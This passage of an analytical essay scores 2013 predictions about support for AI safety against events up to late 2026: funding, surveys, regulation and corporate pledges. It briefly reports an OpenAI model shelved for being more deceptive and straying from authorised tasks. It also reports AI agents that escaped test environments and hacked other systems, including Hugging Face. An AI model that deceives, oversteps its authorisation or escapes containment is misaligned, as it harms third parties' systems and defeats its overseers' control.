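The counts of people come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 of the 1,100 people worked on technical research and the rest on policy, governance and campaigning. The figures are rough because the author estimated the size of each organisation from its website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and its published work. The author first estimated about 50 people for 2015, but agreed this was too high after a reader who had been around at the time remembered at most 30. Other readers thought the analysis undercounted safety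 researchers at the big companies, since it included only 40 technical people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind.

The recent funding figures are sums of the donations in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has set aside for catastrophic risks of every kind. The early figures measure spending and include rough estimates for companies, while the later ones cover only donations. The growth is still very large. One research nonprofit, FAR.AI, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about 17 times what the entire field spent in 2014.

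Karnofsky and Tallinn helped to bring this about. Karnofsky's organisation became the field's largest funder, and Tallinn is paying for $34 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security before releasing models. Karnofsky's forecast that support would be easy to find came true partly because he worked to find it. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but "easy" understates the decade of work and the great deal of a billionaire couple's money that it took.

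Safety's growth is much less impressive relative to the rest of AI. The number of technical safety researchers has risen by about 21 percent a year since 2010. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If the rates are 21 and 35 percent, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers will fall to about a third of its starting value in ten years, since (1.21/1.35)¹⁰ ≈ 0.33. Matthews puts investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 at $650 to $700 billion, more than 350 times the expected safety donations. This comparison excludes AI companies' own safety spending, which they don't publish.

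### What the scientists believe

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether outside researchers would be good at this work. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI didn't try to break them the way a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this was only because nobody took the subject seriously yet. He said that when a field gains some credibility, people get "much smarter about it".

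Karnofsky was right. Safety researchers now routinely attack their own and each other's methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, published the results that led it to put less work into its own sparse autoencoders. The field's members are also spread across universities, companies, charities and governments, roughly as he wanted, and it doesn't depend on people Yudkowsky trained.

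Yudkowsky's 30-year prediction about teaching goals to an AI had already failed by 2017. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) reports that "value learning", the research area closest to what he had in mind, was largely inactive as a separate subject by 2021, although papers on it still appear. It adds that such areas more often merge into other research than disappear. In this case, ordinary chatbot training took over much of the subject.

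Surveys show less encouraging levels of agreement. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The 29 who replied gave an average of 8 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues have since asked much larger groups of AI researchers a similar question, most recently 2,778 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from about half to about 70 percent.

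So researchers came to think the danger deserved more work, but not that it was much larger. These views are consistent, because a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction would justify spending far more than the world was. The survey results also depend on who answers, and people who care about the subject may be more likely to reply.

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky distinguished between two ideas he wanted AI researchers to accept. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thought the field might accept this, and Amodei would have been surprised if it couldn't. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AI that got 90 percent of them right might still create a future with almost nothing of value. Yudkowsky thought the field would never accept that. In the 2023 survey,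 just over half of the respondents considered alignment at least a very important problem, which suggests that something like the first idea has spread, but the survey had no question about the second.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows how far someone can take the danger seriously without accepting Yudkowsky's estimate of it. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls that he spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, yet gave the classic disaster, in which an AI destroys humanity while pursuing some arbitrary goal, a chance of about 2 percent. He says he got this number by taking the geometric mean of what he thought his two groups of friends would consider sane, 50 percent and 0.1 percent:

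√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

He was joking about the rigour of the method, and he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely. But many people who have to form a view on this subject do something similar, and settle on an estimate somewhere between those of experts who disagree by a factor of hundreds.

### Ten years of talk and the turn of 2023

The wider public began to hear about the problem in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which he had been writing during the debate. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking drew attention to the subject that year, and that by 2016 the Obama administration was trying to understand it. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg publicly dismissed the problem. For most of the decade governments studied AI, but none regulated the most capable models as a danger to the public.

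Scientists, companies and governments gave AI safety more public support within a year of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no company did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their models.

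President Biden then ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration about the risks. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. Leading developers and philanthropists also created a joint fund for safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at just over $10 million, a small sum for companies as large as these developers.

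By the end of 2023, Karnofsky had clearly been right that AI risk would get attention. Heads of government were discussing it, although Yudkowsky had thought nobody could explain it to them.

Events over the next two years fit his claim less well. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States dropped "safety"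 from its own institute's name in June.

American states moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. In September Newsom signed a milder law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one in December. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

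### The scramble of 2026

In 2026, the pressure to slow down came partly from inside AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk supported the call.

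In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, waiting that long would mean giving up as much progress as developers used to make in four to six months. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

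OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to shelve the release, and this is probably the clearest case of a leading company giving up something valuable for safety.

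On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord's title sounds more ambitious than its text is. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

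In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits was too broad. Casar has since said that his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill has not become law, but two politicians have now proposed legislation on the intelligence explosion, which belongs to a family of ideas that Yudkowsky had thought politicians could not understand.

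The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

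That case will test how far the law reaches. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, including tests of this kind. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only after the stage at which the most alarming incidents so far took place.

### How much of this is binding

In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, the federal government still relies mostly on voluntary commitments. The accord is voluntary, like the promises of July 2023. Such promises can still be useful, because an outside auditor may find problems that a company then fixes out of embarrassment. But they offer little protection in Miller's race, because a company that keeps its promise can't be sure its rivals will keep theirs, and it has the most reason to break its promise when the race is close.

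Amodei's proposal for a law makes sense in these terms, because a company that waits 90 days alone loses ground, while a rule for everyone leaves their order roughly unchanged. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). He had a fair point about motive, since Anthropic is a leading developer and can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new rival can. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic down, and a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for that. Whether the plan favours large companies would depend on details such as how big a developer has to be before the rules apply.

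Competition continued in the meantime. OpenAI released another flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. This shows how short a delay can be when the company alone decides when to end it. OpenAI hadn't necessarily abandoned its standards, because the new model may well have been safer.

Karnofsky's idea that talk of national security brings caution has also proved only partly right. The same talk gives politicians a reason to hurry, since they don't want a rival country to get the technology first. American policy in 2025 followed this reasoning quite closely. In 2013 Yudkowsky suspected that a request for AI to fight terrorists would be better received than a request to make AI safe, and for about a year and a half he looked right.

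### Arguments, products and incidents

The arguments were available long before most people acted on them. In a recorded conversation in 2009, Yudkowsky failed to convince Aaronson that superhuman AI might be close. Aaronson said it could plausibly take thousands of years. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do, and soon afterwards accepted the job at OpenAI.

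Matthews describes another obstacle, the silence of respectable institutions, which he took in 2015 as evidence that the danger wasn't real. He thought that if it were, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and insurers would be preparing for a shock. But people in those institutions could look at one another and draw the same conclusion. Sinick had suspected that something similar happened before the financial crisis, when people left a risk to somebody else. It took a product anyone could use, ChatGPT, to change this, and the joint statement Matthews had been waiting for came six months after its release.

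This fits the watershed theory better than it fits any other prediction from the meeting. Amodei and Karnofsky deserve credit for it, though neither said what the watershed would be. Yudkowsky had mentioned a possible watershed "in 30 years", and it came in nine. He tended to assume that people would keep behaving as they did in 2013, which resembles a mistake Aaronson later recognised in himself. Aaronson had treated his ignorance about AI's future as a reason to expect things to stay roughly the same, and had asked for evidence only from people who predicted change.

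Arguments still had a strong influence on a small group of researchers and donors who had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. They built up the field between 2014 and 2017, before there was any product to worry about. When governments suddenly wanted advice in 2023, they could turn to people who had been thinking about the subject for years. Without them, the response would probably have been slower and more confused, although there is no way to test this.

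Incidents became a third cause in 2026. The escapes and attacks that summer were public and easy to understand, though they did too little damage to count as the growing disasters that would have made Yudkowsky more optimistic.

The incidents had their clearest effect in Brussels, where the planned investigations are about them. They may also have influenced OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1, because the model's reported faults included the kind of behaviour that had just caused the company so much trouble. Their link to the other events is weaker. The employees' letter appeared nine days after OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents attacking Hugging Face, but it was about the speed of automated research, and organising more than 1,000 signatories takes time. By Yudkowsky's 2013 reasoning, a few warnings of this sort are modest grounds for hope.

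### Scoring the claims about support

| Claim | Attention | Agreement | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: powerful people will back caution once they hear of a security risk | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Yudkowsky: it may be impossible to get such backing | Failed | Partly held | Partly held |
| Amodei: a watershed will make people take the danger seriously | Held | Partly held | Not part of the claim |

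Both men get "partly held" for binding action because each was right on a weak reading. Europe and some American states have passed enforceable rules, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could achieve. But the US government, which has the most power over the leading companies, relies on promises, and Karnofsky's wording suggested that binding action would be easier to get. The agreement column is similar because many influential people now say that AI could be catastrophic, while others with at least as much power think the larger danger is falling behind.

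Yudkowsky expected that no series of growing disasters would come first. This can't be tested yet, because such a series could still happen. Christiano correctly forecast that AI's progress would be visible in advance and that governments and researchers would grow more concerned. Muehlhauser's "probably not" on whether elites would handle AI well can't be judged until that AI exists. He was right that safety measures would be late and patchy, but the signals he feared might be missing were plain to see.

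Wei Dai's forecast came closest to what happened in 2026. He expected steady progress in AI and apparent progress in controlling it, followed by a scramble to slow AI down and find better methods of control. In September 2026, the heads of four rival developers backed a slowdown, and within three months the White House had set its deadlines and the Commission was preparing its first cases. He also expected the scramble to come too late, and it is not yet clear whether it did.
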